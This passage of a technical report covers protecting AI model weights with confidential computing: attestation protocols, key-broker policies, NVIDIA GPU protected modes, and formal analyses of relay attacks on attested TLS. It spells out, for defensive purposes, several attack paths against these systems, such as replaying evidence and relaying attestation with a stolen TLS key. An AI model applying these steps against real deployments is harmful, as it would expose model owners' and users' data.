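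Even a strict policy leaves the host some freedom. Edgeless Systems acknowledges that its policy checks do not stop the host from leaving out a container, starting containers in a different order, or dropping environment variables (settings passed to a program when it starts). For example, if the provider's program checked the order of the model's chunks only when a certain variable was present, the operator could turn the check off by omitting that variable. NVIDIA warns that environment variables from Kubernetes remain untrusted unless Trustee supplies them as sealed secrets.

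### The four messages

Two helper programs run in the VM beside the container. The Confidential Data Hub requests secrets, and the Attestation Agent collects evidence. They talk to the key broker using *KBS Attestation Protocol*, which Ma, Hunt and colleagues developed. It has four steps:

1. **Request.** The VM sends the protocol version and its type of TEE, such as "snp" or "tdx".
2. **Challenge.** The broker replies with a nonce and a cookie that identifies the session.
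3. **Attestation.** The VM creates a temporary key pair and sends the public key, the nonce and the evidence. It may include the initdata file.
4. **Response.** If the evidence passes, the broker returns a signed token with the results. The VM can then request the model's key, using either the token or the cookie.

The nonce prevents replay. Without it, the operator could record the evidence of an approved machine, tamper with the machine, and then send the old evidence. The temporary key pair ties the evidence to one recipient. The private key stays in the TEE, and the hardware signs a report containing the hash of the public key and nonce. The broker can therefore verify that the public key came from a VM with these measurements. If the operator replaces the public key with its own in transit, the hash no longer matches.

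The agent ties in GPU evidence the same way, by collecting a report from each GPU and then putting a hash of those reports into the CPU's report. Confidential Containers' *Attestation with Trustee* explains that nobody can then remove, replace or recombine the GPU reports in transit. This alone does not rule out relay attacks, in which an attacker passes off genuine evidence from one machine as evidence about another.

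The 400 GB model needs several GPUs, and NVIDIA requires all the GPUs in a multi-GPU server to go to a single confidential VM. The attestation tokens for several GPUs can be too long for a web request header, so NVIDIA's *Attestation* tells users to switch Trustee to a shorter format.

### From evidence to a decision

The Attestation Service first checks that the signatures lead back to the chips' manufacturers and that the certificates are still valid. In a standard installation, Trustee sends the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's online service for these checks, so the provider also depends on that service being trustworthy and available. NVIDIA can revoke its approval of a version of the GPU's driver or start-up firmware, and its *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* tells users with a revoked version to switch to another.

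An attestation policy then compares the measurements with the reference values and gives each device a verdict, the best of which is "affirming". A sample policy in Red Hat's *Trustee 값, 정책 및 시크릿 구성*, the Korean edition of a guide to configuring Trustee, starts with failing scores and improves them only when a measurement matches, so forgetting to register a reference value causes a refusal rather than a leak.

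A second policy, the resource policy, sets which secrets a machine with a given verdict may receive. Trustee's default here is much looser. It accepts evidence from any genuine TEE, and Confidential Containers acknowledges that it gives no guarantee about the software inside. A confidential VM running the operator's own software would pass, which is much the same gap as in Azure's sample policy.

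Confidential Containers also publishes stricter samples that require an affirming verdict, but only for the device called "cpu0". They do not check the GPU's verdict or the initdata hash, although resource policies can check that hash. A provider that copied one of these samples would have to add a condition for each GPU, and another for initdata unless its attestation policy already covers it. NVIDIA's configuration template does require approval of both the CPU and the GPU.

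The table below applies a small policy with all these conditions to four attempts to get the key. The values are invented, and the hashes are cut to four characters.

| Check | Expected | Approved container | Old firmware | GPU protection off | Altered image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU firmware version | 11 or 12 | 12 | **9** | 12 | 12 |
| Launch measurement | a41f | a41f | a41f | a41f | a41f |
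| Initdata hash | 7c20 | 7c20 | 7c20 | 7c20 | **e95b** |
| GPU protection mode | on | on | on | **off** | on |
| GPU firmware and driver | approved | approved | approved | approved | approved |
| Decision | | Release key | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The machine with old firmware is genuine, and its signature is valid. It fails only because version 9 is not on the list. Version 9 may be excluded because it has a flaw, fixed in version 11, that lets the host read a VM's memory.

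In the attempt with GPU protection off, nothing is wrong with the CPU. A resource policy that checked only "cpu0" would release the key, and the weights would be in GPU memory that the host can read. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* requires that the launch, the attestation or the key release fail in this case. Since the operator controls the launch, the provider should make sure that its own broker refuses to release the key.

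An operator who alters the image can also edit initdata so that the VM will accept it, but the changed hash reveals the edit. If the operator swaps the image and leaves initdata alone, the evidence looks the same as the approved container's, so the broker has no reason to refuse the key. The VM still checks the image when downloading it and will not start the swapped one.

### What the specification can establish

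kvant walks through similar attempts by an imaginary administrator, who tries to run a command in the container, edits initdata, swaps the image and finally tries to read users' traffic. For each attempt it names the check that should stop it. Reading a design this way also turns up gaps such as the missing GPU condition in the sample policies. If every part works as described, the administrator gets nothing.

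Reading the specification would not reveal whether the Kata agent has a bug that lets a forbidden request through, or whether somebody has extracted a processor's signing key. NVIDIA's appendix lists tests that a deployment must pass, with the expected result of each and the records to keep, but whoever builds the system has to run them. Ylinen and Feldman-Fizthum state that their assessment of Confidential Containers is neither a security audit nor an independent assessment.

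### How the key reaches the container

If the resource policy allows the request, the broker fetches the model's key from storage and generates a new symmetric key for this one reply. It encrypts the model's key with the symmetric key, and encrypts the symmetric key with the public key the VM sent during attestation. Only the VM has the matching private key, so only it can decrypt the reply.

The whole exchange runs over HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic, but Ma and colleagues consider that insufficient. HTTPS lets the VM verify that it has reached the right broker, but the broker cannot tell from HTTPS whether the other end of the connection is inside the TEE. The operator could run a program on the host that accepts the reply and reads it. The protocol does not specify how the VM gets the broker's public key. In kvant's design, the broker's certificate is in initdata, so the operator cannot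 replace it unnoticed.

The broker handles the model's key in readable form. By default, Trustee keeps secrets as files on its own disk. It can also keep them in an HSM, but Confidential Containers explains that this option stores the readable key there and takes it out when a container needs it, rather than using the HSM to wrap and unwrap keys. Anyone who can read the broker's memory can therefore take the key, so the HSM protects it less than a provider using Trustee might expect. AWS's vault instead encrypts the key directly to the enclave, without a separate broker.

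So the broker has to run somewhere that the operator's staff cannot reach. The Confidential Containers project suggests running it on a local server, with a trusted third party or in another TEE. kvant runs Trustee on an IBM mainframe system with its own form of confidential computing. That keeps kvant's administrators out if IBM's hardware works, but the provider then has to check this second system as well. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a relying party could ask a verifier to go through attestation before accepting its verdicts. Somebody still has to check the first machine in such a chain, and the simplest option is for the model provider to run the broker on its own premises.

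The provider's program uses the data-encryption key to check and decrypt the 5,961 chunks in the VM's protected memory, then sends the weights to the GPUs over the encrypted link. The service can then accept prompts. kvant warns that users' encrypted connections must also end inside the VM. Many clusters decrypt traffic at a shared entry point before passing it on, which would let the operator read every prompt even though the weights were safe.

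### Who sets the reference values

Birkholz and colleagues expect manufacturers to supply most reference values, and the owners of the verifier and the relying party to write the policies that use them. In the running example, the model provider should control both the reference values and the policies.

In Trustee, this control belongs to whoever has an administrator's private key, which lets them add reference values and replace both policies. Reference values can also be changed without the key. If Trustee runs on Kubernetes with the project's own installer, they are in an ordinary configuration object that a cluster administrator can edit, and Confidential Containers says that such a cluster must be trusted. A separate tool can also send values directly to the reference-value service, which normally takes signed messages but by default also accepts an unsigned test format. A provider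 should therefore make sure that nobody else can reach the service over the network.

Updates cause most of the work. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* lists the changes that alter the evidence or require new approval, including updates to processor firmware, GPU drivers, guest images and the Kata agent's policy. Red Hat's sample policy checks whether a firmware version is on a list, not whether it is recent enough. If the operator moves its servers from version 12 to version 13 before the provider has approved it, every container that restarts will fail attestation, even if version 13 is safer. NVIDIA wants the new reference values in place before a production key is released. kvant reports that most deployments spend more effort managing these values than writing policies.

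An update can also make a policy too permissive. Trustee stores reference values as lists by default, so adding version 13 leaves versions 11 and 12 valid. NVIDIA tells operators to preserve the old values when they update the guest software, so they can roll back if the new version fails. But if version 11 has a serious flaw, an operator that wants the weights can keep one server on version 11 and request the key from there. The provider has to delete the old value eventually, and any machine the operator has not updated by then will lose access at its next restart. A sensible order is to approve the new version, give the operator a short deadline to update, and then remove the old one.

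### Why revoking a key does not take back the weights

A provider that discovers a problem can disable the model's key. According to NVIDIA's acceptance tests, decryption should then fail the next time the container starts. But a container that is already running no longer needs the vault, because the weights are in GPU memory. It can keep serving the model until somebody stops it.

A change to the reference values may not take effect immediately, because the session cookie and the token let a VM request more secrets without repeating attestation. The sample token in *KBS Attestation Protocol* is valid for eight hours. A VM that passed attestation at eleven in the morning could still use such a token that afternoon, even if the provider had removed its firmware from the approved list at noon. The broker encrypts its replies to the public key in the token, so a thief who copies only the token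 cannot read them. In an emergency, the provider should also change the resource policy, because the broker evaluates it at every request. Trustee has a built-in policy that refuses all requests.

Repeated attestation could shorten the delay. *Reference Interaction Models for Remote Attestation Procedures* (Birkholz, Eckel and colleagues, 2026) describes a streaming form of attestation as well as the usual challenge and reply. A second check would help the provider mainly with things that can change after launch, such as the state of a GPU or the list of revoked certificates. The launch measurement stays the same while the VM runs, so checking it again would not reveal that an attacker had since broken into the serving software.

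A failed check must also have a consequence. The provider could program its serving software to request fresh approval every hour and erase the weights if it gets none. An operator that cut the network connection would then lose the service within the hour. But an attacker who controls the software can skip the check, and one who has already copied the weights no longer needs the container, the broker or the key.

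## What researchers found inside NVIDIA's GPU protection

The provider's program has now decrypted the weights in the confidential VM's memory and must move them to the GPUs, which can compute only on unencrypted data. NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode is meant to protect the weights during the transfer and once they are on the GPUs. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* notes that, on machines without such protection, researchers had already reconstructed deep-learning models by spying on memory and PCIe traffic.

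NVIDIA documents the mode only in outline, so researchers at IBM Research and Ohio State University worked out much of the rest for the H100 and presented their findings at the MLSys conference in 2026. They added logging to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, intercepted the calls its closed-source drivers made to other software, and compared what they saw with NVIDIA's patents.

### How the GPU enters its protected mode

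The operator switches the mode on by changing a setting in a small memory chip attached to the GPU, and the change takes effect at the next reset. The GPU then starts its firmware in stages. A security processor boots first and checks the first piece of firmware for the GPU System Processor (GSP), the controller that manages the GPU. That piece checks the rest. Each piece needs NVIDIA's signature, so modified firmware should not run.

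Next, the NVIDIA driver in the confidential VM and the GSP agree on a shared secret. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes this as a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties compute the same secret without revealing it to an eavesdropper who sees every message. Both ends derive their session keys from this secret. The researchers counted 44 session keys on an H100: six for the GSP, six for a security processor called SEC2, and 32 for the eight copy engines, which move data in and out of the GPU. Each copy engine has separate keys for each direction and, within each direction, for the operating system and ordinary programs.

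Most of the GPU's memory becomes a protected region. A firewall blocks the host from this region and from most of the control registers, the small storage cells that configure the GPU. If a program on the computing cores tries to write outside the region, the hardware stops it with a memory fault. Copy engines can write outside the region, but they encrypt the data on the way.

Nertney and Mandakolathur describe how NVIDIA blocks other routes an operator could use to get into an ordinary GPU. The mode disables the hardware debugging port. It lets the server's maintenance computer, which technicians use to control machines remotely, see only information about the GPU's health. It also turns off the performance counters, because they could reveal what a program is doing. Developers can turn them back on in a development mode, but NVIDIA (2025) notes that a GPU in that mode fails attestation.

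### Through the staging buffer

The GPU cannot access the confidential VM's private memory, and the VM cannot write directly into the protected region. The two exchange data through a staging buffer, also called a bounce buffer, in ordinary host memory that the operator can read.

NVIDIA's software in the VM therefore encrypts the 400 GB model's weights again with AES-GCM, this time under a session key, and puts the result in the buffer. A copy engine fetches it, checks the tag, and decrypts it into the protected region. Results return through the same steps in reverse.

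Each end keeps its own count of messages and uses it as the nonce. If the operator resends an old message, the tag no longer matches because the receiver's count has increased. The provider had to devise its own check on the order of the stored chunks, but NVIDIA's software checks the order of these messages.

NVIDIA writes that if the count runs out in the mode that joins eight Hopper GPUs, transfers fail and the application crashes, which is at least safer than reusing a nonce. The August 2025 software could not replace session keys during a run in that mode or on Blackwell GPUs. NVIDIA warns that an attacker with full access to the host could collect ciphertext for as long as one key is in use and try to break it. On the eight-GPU Hopper servers, its remedy is to shut down the VM and start a new one.

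### The GPU's certificates and its report

Every GPU leaves the factory with a secret key fused into the chip and a certificate for that key. At start-up, the GPU derives an attestation key from the fused secret and measurements of its firmware, so different firmware produces a different attestation key. The GPU uses this key to sign its reports.

A verifier receives a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies its attestation and identity certificates, and the driver supplies the other three, ending with NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier discards the root it received and uses its own copy, because a compromised driver could have supplied a false one. It then checks through an NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.

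The GPU's attestation report has room for 64 measurements and identifies the versions of the driver and of the GPU's start-up firmware. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of reference values for those two versions and compares the measurements one by one. If they all match, software in the VM can mark the GPU as ready. The driver accepts no work until the GPU is marked as ready. NVIDIA also lets users set this mark by hand, so a provider should rely on the attestation report rather than the mark.

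NVIDIA therefore makes the GPUs, acts as the certificate authority and supplies the reference values. A model provider can refuse a version that NVIDIA has approved, but it cannot independently check whether the closed firmware behind an approved hash is sound. The chain also proves only that some genuine GPU signed the report, and the laboratory attack TEE.fail exploited this by using evidence from another GPU.

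### What the host can still see

To test how much the firewall hides from a curious administrator, the researchers wrote a program that read the GPU's whole 16 MB window of control registers four bytes at a time, in about 4.2 million reads. With the protection off, roughly 333,000 addresses (7.94%) returned a value. With it on, 1,042 (0.02%) did, and the rest returned zero (99.78%) or an error (0.19%).

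Some registers have to stay visible so that the operator can manage the card. But NVIDIA does not document what most of them do, so nobody outside the company can say whether all 1,042 are harmless. The researchers asked NVIDIA to explain them. Their scan only read the registers, so it does not show what a host could achieve by writing to them.

They then followed data along the six paths between the confidential VM and the GPU.

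| Path | Exposed to the host | Protected |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's commands to the GSP | Message headers and queue positions | Contents of commands and replies |
| Driver's memory transfers through the GSP | Rough size of large transfers, from their timing | The data |
| Reports of memory faults | The moment a new fault occurs | Contents of the reports |
| Unified virtual memory | Set-up commands, queue positions and completion signals of one start-up channel | All later commands, and the set-up commands against changes |
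| Memory scrubbing | Erase commands and completion signals | Erase commands against changes |
| CUDA programs, including weights and training data | Unknown | Unknown |

The first path exposed the most information. The driver sends commands to the GSP through a queue in shared memory, which the researchers read from the hypervisor, as a malicious operator could. The commands were encrypted, but their headers were in plaintext.

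An attacker can easily find the queue. A table lists the address of every part of it, and the first entry is the table's own address, so the attacker can step through memory one 4,096-byte page at a time until a page begins with its own address. The headers show how many blocks each message fills, which is often enough to identify the type of command if the message is longer than one block. The researchers say the operator could also make the GSP skip, repeat or reorder commands by changing the queue positions, but they report no experiment in which they did this.

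For the second path, the researchers timed 4,394 transfers over the life of one VM. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, but those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. An operator could therefore estimate the size of a transfer but not read its contents. This reveals little about the weights, since the operator can already see the sizes of the encrypted model files. The fault reports reveal even less, because faults are rare.

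Unified virtual memory moves data between the processor's memory and the GPU's as a program needs it. In the protected mode, it starts with a single channel to SEC2, which sets up 16 pairs of further channels. An attacker could tamper with the first channel's queue to direct SEC2 to a forged list of commands, but SEC2 checks the signature on each command and should reject the forgery. The later channels keep their queues inside the protected region and receive encrypted commands.

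SEC2 scrubs (overwrites) memory that a program no longer needs. Because SEC2 can decrypt but not encrypt, the host can fake its signal that scrubbing has finished. The driver might then reuse memory that still holds old data. This alone should not expose one customer's weights to the next, because the memory stays inside the protected region, and a reset wipes it and deletes the session keys before the host can see the memory.

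The researchers could find out least about the sixth path, which carries the weights. CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for running general programs on GPUs, and the part that handles bulk data is closed-source. The researchers saw it fetch the copy engines' session keys and call encryption functions in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library. This is consistent with NVIDIA's account of encrypted transfers. But they call their description of this path speculation and rate both its secrecy and its protection against changes as unknown.

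The researchers found exposed metadata and timing but no exposed weights, and they could not confirm that the 400 GB are safe on the way to the GPU. For the flaws they found, they recommend encrypting the headers and queue positions and making transfer timing uniform. They disclosed their findings to NVIDIA's product security team, and the paper includes no reply. Newer drivers have a separate pair of keys for scrubbing. One of these keys is still unused, and the researchers guess that NVIDIA may eventually use it to encrypt the erase commands.

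The researchers' test machine had eight H100s, but its software allowed only one GPU per confidential VM, so they could not examine traffic between GPUs. They used drivers from the 550 and 570 series, and NVIDIA has since run its own benchmarks on version 595. They also had to infer what happens inside the chip. For example, NVIDIA said in a talk that the processor that boots first handles attestation, but its patents assign that job to SEC2. The researchers think the discrepancy doesn't affect security, because both are inside the trusted boundary.

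A break-in to the confidential VM would be far more serious than any of the leaks the researchers found. The VM holds the session keys and configures the GPU, so an attacker who controls it doesn't need to attack the link between the VM and the GPU.

### Is GPU memory encrypted?

NVIDIA leaves the H100's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) unencrypted. It considers the memory safe from common physical tools such as interposers because it is in the same package as the processor. An attacker would have to open the package, which the researchers consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip. Jain and colleagues were therefore right to describe the weights there as unencrypted and protected only by access controls. The GPU rental company Spheron contradicts NVIDIA by advertising that the H100 encrypts every write to its HBM.

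In the Blackwell generation, whether GPU memory is encrypted depends on the product. The RTX PRO 6000 has its memory outside the processor's package, and NVIDIA states that it encrypts traffic to that memory. In the same document, NVIDIA makes no such statement about the B200, which uses HBM. Asad and Grunseid wrote that the B200's memory is encrypted, but NVIDIA's documents do not support this, so a cautious provider should assume that the weights there are unencrypted too.

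For the newest generation, Rubin, NVIDIA promises to protect "GPU execution, memory, and register states" without specifying encryption. That wording would fit either method.

### Several GPUs in one protected VM

A 400 GB model does not fit on one GPU, so the provider also has to consider the links between GPUs. On Hopper, the generation of the H100 and H200, the only multi-GPU option is Protected PCIe, which gives all eight GPUs of a server, and the four switches that connect them, to a single VM. It encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs but not the NVLink traffic among the GPUs. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* explains that encrypting the NVLink traffic would slow the system down. Someone who tapped those links in the operator's building would see the model's intermediate results. These results could reveal something about users' prompts and, if enough were collected,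 perhaps about the weights.

Blackwell has encryption hardware for NVLink, but the software came later. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described up to eight Blackwell GPUs in one VM with encrypted links, while NVIDIA's release notes from the same month listed support for only one. In a thread on NVIDIA's forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user found that NVLink did not appear in a protected VM with eight GPUs, and was told to wait for a later release. A user later confirmed in the same thread that eight B200s work with full NVLink encryption under driver 590. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its container architecture, first fully released in May 2026, list the B200 for both single-GPU and multi-GPU use.

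| Hardware and mode | GPUs protected together | Links between GPUs | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200, single GPU | 1 | Not used | Plain |
| H100 or H200, Protected PCIe | 8 | Plain | Plain |
| B200 | 1, or up to 8 | Encrypted | No claim of encryption |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 1 | Not used | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Encrypted | "Protected", method not stated |

For the running case, the B200 is the better choice of the first two generations. All of a server's GPUs must go to one VM, so the provider has to rent the whole server even if the model doesn't need every GPU. It can't share the spare GPUs with another tenant, and NVIDIA doesn't support dividing a single GPU among customers in this mode either.

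Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protection from a server to a rack. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection among 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. This report found no outside study testing that claim comparable to the one on the H100, so it treats the claim for now as a description of what the design is meant to do.

NVIDIA also offers Confidential Bare-Metal, in which an AI lab controls a dedicated machine and all the software on it. The lab doesn't have to trust the infrastructure owner, but NVIDIA points out that it must trust its own host software and administrators. This might suit a provider that has to rent whole servers anyway, though it would need to guard against its own staff.

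### Direct access instead of staging buffers

The researchers found much of the exposed information in the shared memory that the staging buffers require. Programmers have to decide whether to encrypt each item, and they can miss some. A newer standard called TDISP removes the need for the buffers. After the VM has checked the GPU's identity and measurements, the GPU can read and write the VM's private memory directly, while hardware at both ends encrypts everything that crosses the PCIe link.

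TDISP should close many of the leaks, but it also lets a faulty or compromised GPU do more harm. Such a GPU can reach the VM's private memory, whereas staging buffers limit it to what the VM has placed in shared memory. On Intel's version, the GPU therefore has to join the VM's trusted computing base.

The processor, the GPU and any switch between them must all support the standard. Superuser's report on a 2025 conference talk by NVIDIA's Zvonko Kaiser described the hardware as ready, with software and standards work remaining. As of driver 590, both Hopper and Blackwell still used staging buffers. Linux gained its first support for the link encryption and device checks with version 6.19 in February 2026. The container architecture that NVIDIA released that May specifies an older guest kernel, 6.18.5.

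### Ascend-CC, a design that trusts only the accelerator

NVIDIA's scheme needs a confidential VM on the processor, so a flaw in Intel's or AMD's protection exposes the weights before they reach the GPU. In *ASCEND-CC*, Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024) tried to do without the confidential VM. The team, from Huawei's research centre in Zurich and ETH Zurich, changed the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A neural processing unit (NPU), a type of AI chip. They treated the entire host as hostile and trusted only the NPU.

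The model provider and the data owner each agree on a key with the NPU. The provider encrypts the weights and the small programs that perform each operation, such as matrix multiplication, and the data owner encrypts the inputs. The host copies all of this to the NPU but cannot read it. When the host issues the command to run the model, the NPU cuts off the host's access to the memory involved before decrypting. Afterwards it encrypts the answer with the data owner's key and reopens only the part of memory that holds the encrypted answer.

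A hostile host could still misuse its role in scheduling the work, for example by inserting a task that copies some of the weights into the answer. Ascend-CC therefore checks the programs, their order and their locations in memory against codes that the provider and the data owner computed with their keys, and it stops if anything differs. NVIDIA's design needs this check less because its scheduling software runs inside the confidential VM.

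The resulting trusted computing base is much smaller, and the authors report that the protection slowed inference by less than 1%. But they tested it on a 32 GB NPU, where a 13-billion-parameter model ran out of memory on long inputs. The 400 GB model would need at least 13 such chips and protected links between them. Their security analysis is informal and excludes side channels.

Ascend-CC was a research prototype, so it doesn't show that Huawei's current products protect models this way. Apple has built its Private Cloud Compute service on its own chips, and Dhar and colleagues say the service has secure boot and remote attestation. NVIDIA now says its GPUs will help expand that service.

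## Formal analysis of attested connections

Genuine evidence shows that some machine is running the approved container, but not that the encrypted connection ends at that machine. The operator controls the network in between, so it could pass a model provider's questions to an approved machine and present the answers as its own. Knauth, Steiner and colleagues warned of this relay attack in *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018), which combined attestation with TLS, the protocol that secures HTTPS. In 2026, researchers checked mathematically whether later designs prevent the attack.

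### How TLS agrees on its keys

A TLS connection begins with a handshake between a client, which opens the connection, and a server, which answers. In version 1.3 it has four steps:

1. The client sends a random number and a key share, g^x, where x is a secret it has just chosen.
2. The server replies with its own random number and key share, g^y. Each side combines its own secret with the other's share to get g^xy, in the same kind of Diffie-Hellman exchange that the GPU and its driver use. Both derive handshake keys from this shared secret and the two messages.
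3. The server sends its certificate, signs a hash of the conversation so far with the matching private key, and ends with a checksum called Finished.
4. Both sides derive the application key from g^xy and all the messages up to the server's Finished. This key encrypts the actual data.

Anyone on the network can answer a client with their own key share, but they can't produce the signature in step 3 without the private key that matches the certificate. Attested TLS adds evidence from a TEE. Most of the designs in dispute send this evidence in step 3, inside the certificate. Researchers call this intra-handshake attestation.

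### What a proof or a counterexample means

ProVerif is a program that analyses protocols symbolically. It assumes that encrypted data can be read only with the right key, and does not model the mathematics of the encryption. A researcher describes the messages and states a property that should always hold, and ProVerif searches for a way to violate it. *Attestation with Constrained Relying Party* (2023) explains that ProVerif's standard attacker can replay messages, impersonate either party and carry out man-in-the-middle attacks. The researcher can also give the attacker extra capabilities, such as access to a particular private key.

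A counterexample is a sequence of messages that breaks the property. It matters in practice only if a real attacker could do what the model lets its attacker do. A proof covers every run of the modelled protocol, but it does not rule out programming mistakes, chip flaws, or attacks on properties that nobody stated. In the 2023 paper, ProVerif checked all the states of one attestation protocol and found no attack on its three security requirements.

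### Seven bindings and the relay attack

A hardware report has a free field that the software in the VM can fill. In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026), a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden modelled seven choices of what to put in this field. The table combines their list with the updated one in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026).

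| What the evidence contains | Where designers have used it |
|---|---|
| The client's TLS random number | Meta's AI service, at first |
| A separate attestation nonce from the client | |
| The early exporter, a value computed from the client's first message | |
| The server's public key | |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype, Meta's updated specification |
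| Attestation nonce, server's public key and early exporter | An earlier IETF draft |

The property they tested is that the client and the attested server share the same key. For any evidence *ev* and keys *x* and *y*:

Client(ev, x) ∧ Server(ev, y) → x = y

If a client accepts evidence on a connection with key *x*, and the server produced that evidence on a connection with key *y*, then *x* and *y* must be the same. The researchers defined three levels of this property: for the shared secret g^xy, for the client's handshake key, and for its application key. Each level implies the ones before it. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026) quotes a March 2026 report in which the researchers wrote that every binding they had analysed failed even the first level.

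The attack is simplest when the evidence contains only a nonce. Suppose a data owner tries to connect to the container to send it confidential records. The attacker accepts the connection instead, opens a second connection to the real container, and submits the owner's nonce there. The container returns valid evidence. The attacker puts this evidence into its own certificate and signs the handshake with its own key. The owner finds the right nonce and measurements, and encrypts the records to the attacker.

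If the evidence also contains the server's public key, the attacker has to sign step 3 with the matching private key, which should never leave the confidential VM. The attack on these bindings therefore assumes that this key has been extracted. The attacker can then present the container's certificate and evidence, use their own key share, and sign with the stolen key.

All seven bindings fail, but in two quite different situations. A nonce alone fails against an attacker who controls only the network, while the three bindings with a public key fail once the private key has leaked. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that none of the seven prevented relay attacks but does not mention the leaked key.

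The problem arises because the server sends its evidence in step 3, before the application key exists in step 4. The evidence cannot contain a fingerprint of that key, because the key depends on all of step 3, including the evidence. Sardar's team proposed changing the signature in step 3 so that it also ties the evidence to the handshake. This change reaches the second level, but they believe that attestation within the handshake cannot reach the third without breaking other properties of TLS.

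### The attacker's powers and CVE-2026-33697

MITRE's *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* (2026) is an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws. It describes a flaw in Cocos AI, a platform for confidential computing on data from several parties. The flaw has a severity of 7.5 out of 10, or "high". It affects versions from 0.4.0 on both AMD and Intel processors, though the entry is inconsistent about whether 0.8.2, the last version it names, is affected.

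According to the entry, the attacker must first extract the temporary TLS private key through a side channel, physical access to the server, or a transient-execution attack, which exploits work that a processor starts and then discards. The entry rates the attack as local and highly complex, requiring only low privileges. When MITRE published the entry in March 2026, there was no patch, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation.

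Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina of Cocos AI responded to the findings in *TLS and TEEs*. For each connection to their product, they explain, the client sent a random 64-byte nonce, and the server generated a new key pair and put a hash of the public key and nonce in the hardware report. They argue that this is secure if the private key stays in the TEE, but accept that a good design should not depend on that alone. *TEE Anchor* (2026) supports their view. It concludes that an attacker needs a leaked private key to relay evidence that includes the server's certificate, and that, under its assumptions, leaking the key requires a physical attack.

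Sardar and colleagues think keys could also leak in easier ways. Software in the VM generates the TLS key, and the hardware signs whatever the software puts in the free field without checking how the key was made. A copied or rolled-back random-number generator might produce the same key twice. They cite a flaw that could make AMD's Zen 5 processors return poor random values while signalling success, but do not claim it compromised any attested TLS product.

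The September draft lists further advisories for Cocos AI, Contrast and the software company Privasys. Two for Cocos AI have a severity of 9.1. One of these concerns a coding mistake that could let software accept AMD evidence with an empty binding field, which an attacker could exploit without the stolen key. The draft's highest-rated entry concerns Contrast's failure to detect some image substitutions. Judging by its title, this is a problem with container policies rather than TLS.

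Sardar and colleagues also point out that 7.5 exceeds the scores of several published attacks on the processors themselves, and call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The scores are a poor basis for that comparison because some physical attacks have no score, as nobody issued a CVE for them. An attacker might need one of those attacks to steal the TLS key.

Formal analysis found the relay attack, which the security firm Trail of Bits had missed when it reviewed Meta's service. At the time of that review, the service's evidence contained only the client's random number. According to Sardar, the firm confirmed that it had not used formal methods.

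### Diversion to another genuine machine

In a diversion attack, a client reaches a different server from the one it intended. In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) explain that some protocols send evidence in place of the ordinary certificate, so the client checks what software the server runs but not whose server it is. They found diversion attacks in Intel's RA-TLS and an IETF draft. The later relay models start from a version with the diversion problem fixed, so fixing diversion does not prevent relay attacks.

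The operator could divert the connection to an approved container in a room with laboratory equipment. The software and the evidence would still be genuine, but the operator would have better access to the hardware, so the data owner could lose more than a choice of location. An IETF draft on use cases recommends combining attestation with ordinary authentication and binding the evidence to an identifier that the infrastructure provider gives the machine. In a shared centre, the data owner is guarding against that provider, so somebody else would have to vouch for the identifier.

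### Attestation during or after the handshake

Sardar, Fossati and colleagues' *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (2026) proposes attestation after the handshake, with the two endpoints exchanging evidence over the finished connection. By then, both can derive a value unique to that connection, called exported keying material, and include it in the evidence. An attacker in the middle has separate connections to the client and the container, with different values, so evidence from the container's connection fails on the client's.

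The client must not send anything secret until it has checked the evidence. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes another way to enforce this delay. A client-side gate holds back outgoing data while the client checks evidence about the server's key share. The TLS messages do not change.

Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026), in *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*, defend attestation within the handshake. Applications need no new code, and each side knows the other's state as soon as the connection opens. Their current design puts a hash of the first two handshake messages and the server's public key into the evidence. Both sides contribute fresh random numbers and key shares to those messages, so the hash differs for every connection. They argue that this resists relay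 attacks as effectively as exported keying material does. They assume that the TEE generates the private key and never releases it.

They reject two of the alternatives critics have considered. Exported keying material does not exist until the handshake has finished, so evidence sent during the handshake cannot use it. The early exporter is available sooner, but the server contributes nothing to it, and it contains no secret unless the client and server already share a key.

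Sardar and colleagues reply that the new binding also fails to prevent relay attacks, because it contains no shared secret. They add that most uses require repeated attestation, which has to happen after the handshake, so an extra check during the handshake only adds complexity. Sheffer and colleagues have not settled how to repeat attestation on an open connection, and for now they suggest opening a new connection instead.

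On the relay itself, Sheffer's side seems to have the better argument if all the TLS software runs inside the TEE. An attacker with the stolen signing key would still have to use its own key share, but the container would produce evidence only for a handshake that uses the container's share. To use that share, the attacker would also need the secret behind it. The binding is weaker if TLS runs outside the TEE. Sheffer and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised host can then ask the TEE to sign evidence for it, and they rely on the TEE to check that it holds the right private key. The list of seven bindings does not include this design, and Sheffer and colleagues say it still needs formal validation.

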